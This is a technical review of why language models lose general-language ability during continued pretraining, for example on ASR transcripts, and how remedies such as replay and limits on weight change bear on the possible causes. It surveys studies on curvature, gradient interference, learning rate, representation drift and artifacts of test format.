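Watts and colleagues tested the approximation by training 60-million-parameter versions of OLMo further on source code and comparing the predicted rise in general-text loss with the actual rise. The predictions were accurate at low learning rates but became less accurate as the learning rate increased, and they were usually too high. Large updates probably move the weights outside the region where the approximation holds. The formula is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

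They also altered the curvature itself by pretraining some models with a method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. When these flatter models and ordinarily pretrained ones had learned the code equally well, general-text loss had risen by about 0.1 in the flatter models and 0.5 in the ordinary ones. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using the method for the last 50 billion tokens of training reduced forgetting by 31% after further training on mathematics problems, but did not reduce it after training on a music dataset.

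This is causal evidence that the condition of the base checkpoint affects how much it forgets. Watts and colleagues call the later training supervised fine-tuning, but source code needs no labels, so the small-model runs on code probably resembled very short continued pretraining. They measured forgetting with loss and broad benchmarks rather than tests of grammar.

The direction in which weights move also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and then fine-tuned each version with both. At equal performance on the new task, each model forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They suggest that an optimizer shapes the curvature around a checkpoint, and that later updates from the same optimizer fit that shape better.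 The experiment is causal evidence that the choice of optimizer affects forgetting, but only in supervised fine-tuning, and it supports this explanation less directly.

### When domain text and general text conflict

The slope of the general-text loss is near zero at the base checkpoint, but it grows as the weights move away. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives the effect of one further step of size $\eta$ on domain text as

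$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{gen}}^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{domain}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers both losses. If they point in opposite directions, the step improves the model on domain text and makes it worse on general text, which is called gradient interference. If they are perpendicular, the general loss changes only through the smaller effect of curvature.

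An example with a single weight, $w$, shows how conflict develops between the general-text loss and the domain loss. Suppose $w$ is 0 in the base checkpoint, the general-text loss rises as $50w^2$ (a curvature of 100), and the domain loss is lowest at $w = 0.1$. The slope of the general-text loss is zero at the start, so a step of 0.01 towards the domain optimum raises that loss by only 0.005. At $w = 0.05$, the slope is 5 and opposes further domain training, so the next step of 0.01 raises the general-text loss by 0.055, eleven times as much.

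Training on unpunctuated speech transcripts should harm a model's prediction of punctuation more than its subject-verb agreement. Edited prose usually has a punctuation mark after "the dogs are asleep", while these transcripts go straight on to the next word. The verb would mostly be the same in both, because speakers also say "the dogs are" far more often than "the dogs is".

The cleanest evidence for interference comes from a toy system. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained a simulated network on one task and then on a second that ranged from identical to contradictory. Forgetting increased from none to its maximum as the two tasks' gradients changed from aligned to opposed. The evidence is causal because the experimenters set the degree of conflict, but a resistor network is very different from a language model. The experimenters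 also caution that gradient overlap describes conflict only at one point in training.

For language models, the evidence linking opposed gradients to forgetting is correlational and comes from fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) examined questions whose gradients opposed those of a new task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest opposition and only 4 in the third with the weakest. On a test of common sense, it forgot 102 and 10. The two groups of questions may also differ in other ways, such as how confidently the model answered them at first, so opposed gradients are not necessarily the cause.

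### Learning rate, number of steps and distance between corpora

The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move. Suppose training takes $T$ steps of length $\eta$. If all the steps point the same way, the total distance is $\eta T$. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{T}$. Forgetting grows with the square of the distance, so movement in a consistent direction contributes in proportion to $(\eta T)^2$ and random movement in proportion to $\eta^2 T$. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the contribution from consistent movement unchanged but halves the contribution from random movement.

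In real training, features shared by the domain texts move the weights consistently, while differences between batches add random movement. Lowering the learning rate should therefore reduce forgetting until little random movement is left.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6-million-parameter decoders on English to the same loss, then trained them on Spanish web text at different learning rates until all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting of English but needed more steps. At very low rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, and reducing the rate further brought no benefit. They call the second stage fine-tuning, but it was next-word training on text, so it was continued pretraining. The evidence is causal, but it comes from very small models.

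Random movement may also explain why Arumae and colleagues' run harmed RoBERTa more than Peña and Herbold's completed run, even though the learning rates summed over each run were similar. Arumae and colleagues' peak rate was 60 times higher, so random movement would have contributed roughly 20 to 70 times as much. The true difference is probably smaller, because they also used larger batches, which make each step less random. This explanation also doesn't account for the 4.6-point loss that Peña and Herbold measured midway through their run, at the same low learning rate.

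In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured how large an update to the weights of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 can be before general performance suffers. They computed an update from new text and increased its size until the loss rose on the kind of web text the model was originally trained on. When the new text was mostly mathematics, this limit was about a tenth of the limit for the other tests they used.

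They then continued training on a billion tokens, varying the learning rate and the share of mathematics in the data. MMLU scores held up best at learning rates below the limit, while scores on school mathematics problems improved most above it. This is direct evidence from continued pretraining that the learning rate affects both what the model gains and what it loses, although MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning more than grammar.

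Text that is unlike the original training material usually requires larger weight changes, but it doesn't necessarily do more harm. *TFGN* (2026) measured the absolute cosine between gradients from different kinds of text in a modified GPT-2. It was 0.32 for general prose and biomedical text but only 0.003 for prose and Python code, so the gradients for prose and code were almost perpendicular. A small step on biomedical text would thus change the loss on prose much more than an equal step on code, but the absolute values don't show whether the loss would rise or fall.

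### Capacity and overtraining

A model may also forget because it has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a decoder can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on about 120 million tokens (20 per parameter) and another on 100 billion (17,000 per parameter). They then trained both on Spanish, penalizing changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated earlier.

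The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only if it got worse in English. The strength of the penalty determined how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost. In further tests, a strong penalty kept heavily trained models from reaching the target loss in Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same English loss.

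These experiments show that model size and the amount of pretraining affect forgetting. They are less direct evidence that limited capacity is the reason, because Marek and colleagues didn't measure how much information the models stored. The heavily trained model was also better at English to begin with, so it had more ability to lose.

Another explanation is sensitivity to weight changes. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The base model kept improving between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion training tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions. It did no better than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

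Those checkpoints came from a single training run and differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed the difference in learning rate in experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, all of which ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and perplexity rose more in models that had trained longer.

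Random noise contains nothing for a model to learn, so limited capacity can't explain this result. Longer pretraining evidently makes the weights more fragile, which agrees with Watts and colleagues' finding that curvature increases during pretraining. Limited capacity may add to the problem in small models with extreme amounts of training.

How far this applies to larger models is uncertain. The affected OLMo model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B lies between them, at 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. English call transcripts should also take up less capacity than a second language, because a model trained on English already knows most of their words and grammar.

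### Drift in hidden states

Updating a model's weights changes its hidden states. Some researchers treat a large change, or drift, as forgetting. *Stable-Drift* (2025), for example, labels a sample as forgotten if its hidden states shift greatly when training moves from one hospital's data to another's. But learning a new field also changes hidden states, so drift alone isn't evidence of damage.

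One measure of drift compares the vectors directly. If the rows of $X$ are the vectors for a set of texts before training and those of $Y$ are the vectors afterwards, the relative drift is $\lVert Y-X\rVert/\lVert X\rVert$. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, instead compares which texts have similar vectors. After subtracting the average vector from each set, the researcher computes the tables of pairwise similarities $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$, then

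$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Rotating two-dimensional vectors by 90 degrees would give a relative drift of 141% but leave CKA at 1. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that much of the drift in an image network also approximately preserved the similarities between images.

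In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) measured both quantities in a large Qwen model that learned word inflection in seven languages, one after another. The training updated one small set of added weights for all seven languages, a new set for each language that was then merged into the model, or only a built-in table of vectors for short word sequences. Wu then tested the model on mathematics and code, which none of the training covered.

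| What the training updated | Test text | Relative drift | CKA | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of added weights | Mathematics | 97% | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| | Code | 39% | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| New weights for each language | Mathematics | 64% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| | Code | 35% | 0.91 | +0.02 |
| Built-in table only | Mathematics | 26% | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| | Code | 15% | 0.99 | −0.00 |

The largest drift came with the largest improvement in loss, while on code a much smaller drift came with a worse loss. Drift and CKA also give different rankings on mathematics, where the method with the lowest CKA had only the second-largest drift.

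The last layer of the network explains why the size of the drift is a poor guide. A model chooses between "are" and "is" by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed vector for each word. If $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are those vectors and the hidden state shifts by $e$, the gap between the two log-probabilities changes by exactly

$$(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})^{\top} e.$$

Suppose the base checkpoint scores "are" 3.5 higher than "is" and the difference between their word vectors is $(2, 0)$. A shift of $(0, 5)$ leaves the score gap unchanged. A smaller shift of $(-2, 0)$ lowers it by 4, so "is" now scores 0.5 higher. This calculation assumes that the word vectors stay fixed, as they did in Wu's experiment, but continued pretraining usually changes them too.

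Drift was more informative about forgetting when Wu measured it on the learned tasks themselves. The further the hidden states for a language's test words moved after the model had learned that language, the more of it the model tended to forget (rank correlation 0.85). This evidence is correlational and comes from supervised fine-tuning with a single random seed.

Evidence from continued pretraining suggests that large changes can be harmless or even necessary. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained encoders further on biomedical text. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended with an average CKA of about 0.50, so a similar value between a base checkpoint and an adapted model need not indicate serious damage.

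Touchent and de la Clergerie also tested whether the domain gain depended on changes in particular layers. Switching temporarily to next-word prediction raised a French encoder's average score on eight biomedical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. The score reached only 59.3 when they froze the first eight of the encoder's 22 layers during that phase, but 61.2 when they froze the next seven instead. This is causal evidence that the gain depended on changes in the early layers. The study included no general-language tests, so it doesn't show whether those changes also harmed general-language performance.

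Arumae and colleagues trained RoBERTa further with a learning rate that fell by a constant factor at each layer towards the input. Even the smallest factor they tried, 1.3, left the input layer with about a thirtieth of the top layer's rate. With the largest factor, 2.6, RoBERTa averaged 88.28 on general tasks, close to the base checkpoint's 88.30. But in the version they reported in full, the biomedical average fell slightly below the base checkpoint's. These results hint that changes in the early layers may contribute to both domain learning and forgetting, although lower rates also reduce how far the weights move overall.

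### Crowding into few directions

Hidden states may also become crowded, so that most differences between texts lie along a few directions. Researchers call this anisotropy. A common measure uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of the vectors' covariance matrix, which give the amount of variation along each direction. The share in the top $k$ directions is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

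Crowding could harm grammar if it removed the differences between, say, singular and plural subjects, but the measure can rise without removing them. If the eigenvalues are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the top direction has 40% of the variation. If domain training increases only the first eigenvalue, from 4 to 30, that share rises to 83%, but a grammatical distinction along the fourth direction would be as large as before.

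Some concentration of variation along certain directions is normal and may be useful. *SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretrained models already have much of their variation along directions that new tasks need, which helps explain why fine-tuning a small part of the weights is often enough. Its theory and experiments concern supervised fine-tuning and don't test whether more concentration causes forgetting.

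Correcting the crowding directly also appears less effective than limiting harmful shifts. In *REZE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used paired examples from finance, chemistry and programming to adapt models that convert texts into vectors for tasks such as search and classification. In most settings, restricting the shifts specific to individual datasets worked better than transforming the finished vectors to spread them evenly. This comparison is experimental, but the training was supervised and the tests covered the specialist fields. Nobody appears to have tested whether continued pretraining on noisy text increases crowding and thereby weakens grammar.

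### Poor subword splits

Misrecognized words could also cause problems if the tokenizer splits them into pieces that ordinary words also use, because training on many meaningless fragments might disturb the vectors of those pieces. A simple measure of this splitting is the average number of tokens per word. If a clean passage of 1,000 words becomes 1,200 tokens and its noisy version, also 1,000 words long, becomes 1,500, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

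This mechanism is more plausible for misspelled posts and badly scanned pages than for ASR transcripts. Speech recognition systems mostly replace one real word with another, and the French broadcast system could output only words on a fixed list. When "Leicester" becomes "less time", the tokenizer is unlikely to split either of the new words, because both are very common. Missing capitals may matter more, because some tokenizers keep "Leicester" whole but split "leicester".

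The available evidence concerns specialist vocabulary. Touchent and de la Clergerie cite a 2021 argument by Gu and colleagues that a mismatched vocabulary is the main obstacle in continued pretraining on biomedical text. That argument concerns performance in the new domain, and a model could handle medical terms badly without losing any general grammar. No published experiment appears to link the splitting of misrecognized words to such a loss. A direct test would add the same number of errors to two copies of the same transcripts, with errors that are whole words in one copy and misspellings that the tokenizer splits in the other. It would then continue pretraining a model on each copy and compare the two models on minimal pairs.

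## When a lower score reflects unfamiliar form, not lost knowledge

Continued pretraining can lower a model's test score without damaging its grammar or its knowledge. A model trained further on ASR transcripts may have adapted to text without capitals, commas or line breaks, while most tests use edited prose. Many tests also present questions in a fixed layout, with lettered options and a few solved examples, and the adapted model may respond to that layout differently from the base checkpoint. Form alone can have large effects. For example, adding full stops closed most of FlauBERT's parsing gap on speech.

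A score drop caused by unfamiliar form still matters to anyone who needs the model to handle edited text. But a developer could often fix it by changing the punctuation or the prompt, which would not restore lost knowledge of grammar.

### How line breaks can distort perplexity

Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, continued the pretraining of five decoder models (three sizes of GPT-2, OLMo-1B and LLaMA-7B) on single domains from Wikipedia and from scientific papers. Perplexity on unseen text from the same domain, which further training should lower, fell for the scientific domains but rose for Wikipedia domains such as agriculture and culture. For some of these Wikipedia domains, GPT-2's loss rose even on the first 3% of the training text, which the model had already seen.

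A token-by-token comparison of OLMo-1B's predictions before and after adaptation showed that, whatever the training domain, the model became much worse at predicting single and double line breaks, which make up a substantial share of the test text. Most of the decline came from a few tokens like these, which are unrelated to any domain's subject.

An invented example shows how one type of token can reverse the result. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a text are line breaks.

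| Tokens | Share of text | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 5% | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| All others | 95% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Average | | 2.875 | 3.005 |

Perplexity rises from 17.7 to 20.2, although the model has improved on 95% of the tokens. Without the line breaks, it falls from 20.1 to 18.2. In general, if line breaks make up a share $q$ of the text, their loss rises by $a$ and the loss on other tokens falls by $b$, the average gets worse whenever

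$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b.$$

This may explain why only the Wikipedia domains got worse. They resembled the models' original training text more than the scientific papers did, so the models had less to learn from them. With a small $b$, the same damage to line breaks would outweigh the improvement elsewhere.

The evidence has gaps. Öncel and colleagues report the token analysis for only one of the five models, and they don't report perplexity with the line breaks left out. They also show the 20 domains where perplexity changed most, so a typical domain probably changed less.

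### Why absent tokens become less probable

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, describe how training on text that lacks certain tokens makes a model worse at predicting them. The output layer holds a vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. If the model's hidden state is $h$, it gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$, and the true next token is $y$, the gradient for that vector is

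$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h.$$

Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the true token's vector moves towards $h$ and all the others move away. If commas never occur in the new text, every step pushes the comma's vector away. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is small, but Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which turns a steady series of tiny pushes into full-sized steps.

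Han and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of six models during continued pretraining on Korean. In five of them, loss on general text rose 31 to 51% less when the output-layer weights with the smallest gradients were frozen. These weights belong mainly to tokens that are rare in the Korean text, and the models still learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. Forgetting also increased with the share of general-text tokens that were rare in the new text. For a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics (where the share was 34%), 0.08 after code (56%) and 0.66 after Korean (63%).

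Han and colleagues did not train on ASR transcripts, but transcripts without capitals or punctuation would similarly deprive a model of commas, full stops and capitalized words. Its perplexity on edited prose could therefore rise even if its grammar stayed the same. This damage may also be hard to undo. Editing the shifted vectors after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, apparently because the same part of the model had also adjusted to compensate for the shift.

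This problem should affect minimal pairs less. "The dogs are asleep." and "The dogs is asleep." begin with the same capital and end with the same full stop, so most of the penalty cancels out when a researcher compares the two totals. A fall on BLiMP is therefore better evidence of lost grammar than a rise in perplexity. It isn't conclusive, because an unfamiliar capital or comma early in a sentence could still change the model's prediction of the verb.

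### Losing the ability to learn from a prompt

Large decoders can often work out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found that continued pretraining can damage this ability in a way that perplexity does not reveal. They trained Llama 2 and other models further on Basque, and Llama 2 also on Arabic and Indonesian. They trained one version of each model on only the new language and another on a mixture with 20% English.

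Copain tests in-context learning with 1,050 puzzles that use only numbers or single letters. One prompt lists "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", and the model must infer that the answer is always the largest number. The Basque questions in the table are multiple-choice, with solved examples in the prompt. Scores on both tests are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Perplexity on Basque | Basque questions | Copain |
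|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Continued on Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Continued on Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.18 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Continued on Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8 | 42.0 |
| Continued on Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

The two adapted versions of Llama 2 predicted Basque text about equally well, but the one trained without English was barely better than the base model at answering Basque questions. That version's Copain score fell almost to zero in the first few training steps and then only partly recovered. The gap between the two versions on Basque questions became clear much later, at around step 3,000 of 10,000.

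Elhady and colleagues think the sudden change of language moved the weights too far, too early. After 100 steps, the Basque-only version's weights had moved seven times as far from their starting point as those of the version with English, and after 1,000 steps, fifteen times as far. Two further experiments support this explanation. Llama 2 scored 35.1 on the Basque questions and 42.9 on Copain when English was included in only the first 10% of steps. It scored 34.9 and 42.7 when trained without English but with its weights repeatedly averaged with their earlier values.

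This study concerns new languages rather than noise. Basque made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's original training data, whereas English phone calls are much closer to that data. Llama 3.1 started with a far lower perplexity on Basque and its Copain score barely fell, which suggests that a smaller shift in text does less harm. But Copain's prompts consist largely of commas, colons and line breaks, so a model adapted to unpunctuated transcripts might fail on them because of the punctuation alone.

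English domain text can also weaken a model's response to prompts. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) trained LLaMA-7B further on biomedical, financial or legal text. On biomedical tasks, its average score fell from 44.2 to 41.7 when they prompted it, but rose from 64.2 to 66.5 when they fine-tuned it. Scores on finance tasks followed the same pattern with smaller changes, while scores on law tasks rose with both methods. Cheng and colleagues suggest that text from a single field has too little variety in its question-and-answer patterns. Fine-tuning can hide this kind of loss because it teaches the model the layout of the task.

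The effect can be extreme in models that have already learned to follow instructions. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on news articles and then asked it questions about them. The overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2 out of 100. The model must have stopped giving recognizable answers or broken down altogether, because forgetting a few facts couldn't lower the score that far. When they instead trained it on the same articles recast as instructions with replies, the score was between 35.5 and 36.8. The result comes from a single run, and the same kind of training on scientific papers left the score almost unchanged.

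### Restyling the test

If unfamiliar form lowered the score, the adapted model should do better on a test written like its training text, for instance in lower case without punctuation. The base checkpoint also has to be scored on the restyled test, because restyling can make the test harder for any model that learned from edited prose. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that several unadapted models scored lower on MMLU and on a test of finding facts in long texts when the test text lacked punctuation and common function words.

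These invented accuracies show why the extra measurement matters:

| Model | Standard sentences | Lower case, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 82 | 78 |
| Adapted model, if form explains most of the loss | 76 | 77 |
| Adapted model, if form explains none of it | 76 | 72 |

In the middle row, restyling the sentences raises the adapted model's score by one point and lowers the base checkpoint's by four, so the gap between them shrinks from six points to one. Five of the six points therefore depend on form. The adapted model's gain alone would understate this effect because it leaves out the base checkpoint's drop. In the bottom row, the gap stays at six, so capitals and punctuation aren't the reason, though unfamiliar vocabulary or sentence length still might be. A shrinking gap can also mislead if the restyled test is so hard that both models are close to guessing.

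The audiobook experiment in *GSLM2* compared a decoder trained on ASR transcripts with one trained on correct transcripts. Transcribing the spoken test items lowered both decoders' accuracy on words and story endings by about the same amount. Training on matching text therefore did not consistently reduce the drop, though these ASR transcripts were probably close to correct.

Restyling a test to match the training text can also break the test. In *From Babble to Words*, Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 from scratch on ordinary text and on phonemes, the symbols for speech sounds, and converted the tests to match. The phoneme version had no punctuation. On five extra BLiMP-style tasks, phonemes lowered scores by an average of 11.3%. Three of these tasks used colons and line breaks to show who was speaking, and without them the speakers' names, "A" and "B", became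 stray words. Without those three tasks, the drop was 0.9%. Goriely and colleagues also had to mark where each sentence ended, because a sentence such as "Tim annoys" is ungrammatical only if nothing follows.

### Restyling the training text

A developer could instead add capitals and punctuation to the transcripts before continued pretraining. *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks* (2022), a related study of the French broadcast transcripts, recommends this but leaves it for future work. If the drop in general performance then disappeared, missing punctuation and capitals would be the likely cause. But this wouldn't prove that training on the original transcripts had left the model's knowledge of grammar intact, because punctuation also marks sentence boundaries, which makes grammar easier to learn from the new text.

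The opposite experiment would strip capitals and punctuation from ordinary general text and continue pretraining on that. If scores fell as much as they do after training on transcripts, the change of form would be enough to explain the loss, without recognition errors or conversational grammar. If scores held steady, something else in the transcripts would have to be the cause. To compare sources of text, it is simpler to keep the form constant. Popa and colleagues used the same punctuation for all their Romanian training sets, so punctuation can't explain why models learned less grammar from the captions than from the mixture.

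### Changing how the test is scored

Small changes to a prompt can shift scores by more than most losses attributed to continued pretraining. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. If continued pretraining merely changes which separator suits a model best, a test with one fixed separator could show a large loss. Testing the model with several prompt formats, both before and after continued pretraining, would reveal this.

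Repeating an experiment on more models doesn't remove an error caused by the test itself. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that common-sense scores fell by 3 percentage points in all 12 of its models fine-tuned for Greek. If gains and losses were equally likely, 12 losses in a row would happen by chance only once in 4,096 tries. But the loss came from the way the test elicited answers.

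Comparing the probabilities of the possible answers keeps a model from losing points for phrasing its answer badly, but the prompt can still affect the score. Elhady and colleagues chose answers by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, and the Basque-only model still did badly. A better check is to score the full text of each answer, or to use minimal pairs, which need no prompt. If the loss disappears, the adapted model still gives the right answers higher probability but has trouble with the test's layout. A loss that remains may mean that the knowledge has weakened or that the wording of the question is unfamiliar.

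A researcher can check whether form explains a rise in perplexity by leaving line breaks and punctuation out of the average and counting "The" and "the" as the same word. If the rise disappears, it came from line breaks, punctuation or capitalization. Any rise that remains could still come partly from form, because punctuation affects the model's predictions of later words even when its predictions of punctuation aren't counted.

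### Brief training on clean text

If brief training on clean text restores the score, the model may never have lost the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 people and how to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

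Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was nearly 100% when they retrained it after the first 150 steps of training, and 96% when they retrained it at the end. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts and only stopped giving them as answers.

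The same test is less conclusive for grammar, because quick recovery may be new learning. Grammatical rules apply to sentences the model hasn't seen, so a model that had completely forgotten how reflexives work could relearn the rule from some sentences and apply it to others. It might not need many, since about 30 were enough in Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment.

A researcher could come closer to Zheng and colleagues' design by removing every sentence with a reflexive from the clean text and then testing the model on reflexives. If its score still recovered, direct relearning would be an unlikely explanation, although related constructions might still help. The researcher could also give the same clean text to a model trained only on transcripts from the start. If that model needed 40 million tokens to reach a certain BLiMP score and the adapted model needed only 4 million, the adapted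 model must have kept something useful, which might be the grammar itself or only vocabulary and other knowledge that makes grammar easier to learn.

Facts that a model seems to have forgotten can sometimes be recovered without retraining on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people. The model's recall of older facts collapsed, partly returned while it was still training only on the new ones, then slowly declined. They attribute the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share, which hides them without erasing them. When they removed the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, recall largely returned, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

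The incomplete recovery of the models trained on junk posts doesn't prove that their abilities were gone. When Palit and colleagues used facts about real products instead, recall of the old facts never returned during training, yet the same edit restored it for most of them. But they studied factual recall after fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have tried the edit on a model that lost accuracy on minimal pairs after continued pretraining.

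## What replay and limits on weight change show about the cause

Each of the main remedies for forgetting targets a different suspected cause. Mixing in general text counteracts gradient interference, penalizing weight changes limits how far the weights move, and adding layers gives the model more capacity. If a remedy prevents forgetting, that is evidence for the cause it targets, but only if the model still learns the domain, because blocking all learning would prevent forgetting whatever its cause.

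### Replay as a mixed loss

With replay, a share $\alpha$ of the training tokens comes from general text, so the model minimizes

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{domain}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{gen}}.$$

In the earlier example with a single weight $w$, this is a strict trade-off. The general loss rises by $50w^2$. Suppose the domain loss is $50(w-0.1)^2$ above its minimum. Training without replay ends at $w = 0.1$, where the general loss has risen by 0.5. Training with 10% replay ends at $w = 0.09$, where the general loss has risen by 0.405 and the domain loss is 0.005 above its minimum.

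Replay can work much better in large models. When Thede and colleagues adapted Nemotron to legal text, 10% replay cut loss-based forgetting by 77%, and the model predicted legal text as well as it did without replay. Most of that forgetting was therefore not necessary for learning the domain. A model with billions of weights can fit legal text in many ways, and training on legal text alone does not favor those that preserve its ability to predict general text.

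The best share of replay is much less certain. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter decoder on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They fine-tuned each version on 100,000 worked problems and tested it on school mathematics.

| General text, billions of tokens | Mathematics, billions of tokens | Share of general text | Problems solved |
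|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 19.3% |
| 1.6 | 48.4 | 3% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 42 | 16% | 21.0% |
| 16 | 34 | 32% | 15.2% |

Qi and colleagues recommend a replay budget of "around 5%", but their best mixture contained 16% general text. They may have meant 5% of the original 160 billion tokens, since the general text came to 8 billion.

The evidence that 16% replay is best is weak. On the test's 1,209 problems, that mixture solved only 21 more than the version without replay, a difference of about one standard error. Unexpectedly, 3% replay did worse than none. A shortage of mathematics does not easily explain the low score at 32%, because accuracy in other runs levelled off at about 32 billion tokens of mathematics. Chance differences between runs may explain much of the pattern. The evidence that replay reduces forgetting is stronger. On six tests of common sense and science, models with 8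 billion tokens of replay scored higher than models without it at every length of training.

Larger shifts in the data may justify more replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens of each. Replaying 25% old text was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but replaying 50% was not.

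The same study tested a way to reduce gradient interference directly. Every 500 steps, the method reversed 90% of the weights' latest movement. In theory, this favours updates whose gradients point in similar directions, and it did make learning more stable. But it also keeps the weights closer to where they started, so the benefit supports the distance explanation as much as the interference one.

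### Replay chosen on demand

A fixed share of replay spends as much training on text the model still predicts well as on text it is forgetting. Thede and colleagues' method, Replay on Demand (2026), instead chooses the examples during training. It scores each candidate text $x$ by how much worse the current model predicts it than a reference model does:

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{reference}}(x).$$

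For domain text, the reference is a copy of the model already trained on the domain, so the score measures how much is left to learn. For general text, the reference is the base checkpoint, so the score measures forgetting. The training batch is the highest-scoring half of the candidates. If a legal passage scores 0.4 and a web page 0.1, the legal passage ranks higher. Once training lowers the legal passage's score to 0.05, the web page ranks higher.

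The batch contained no replay at the start, when nothing had yet been forgotten, but replay's share later grew to between 19% and 32%. On legal text, Nemotron learned as much as with a fixed 10% share, but loss-based forgetting was 43% lower (0.071 instead of 0.125), and task-based forgetting was 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The larger amount of replay can't explain all of the benefit, because the method still led to substantially less forgetting than random selection when the average share was the same.

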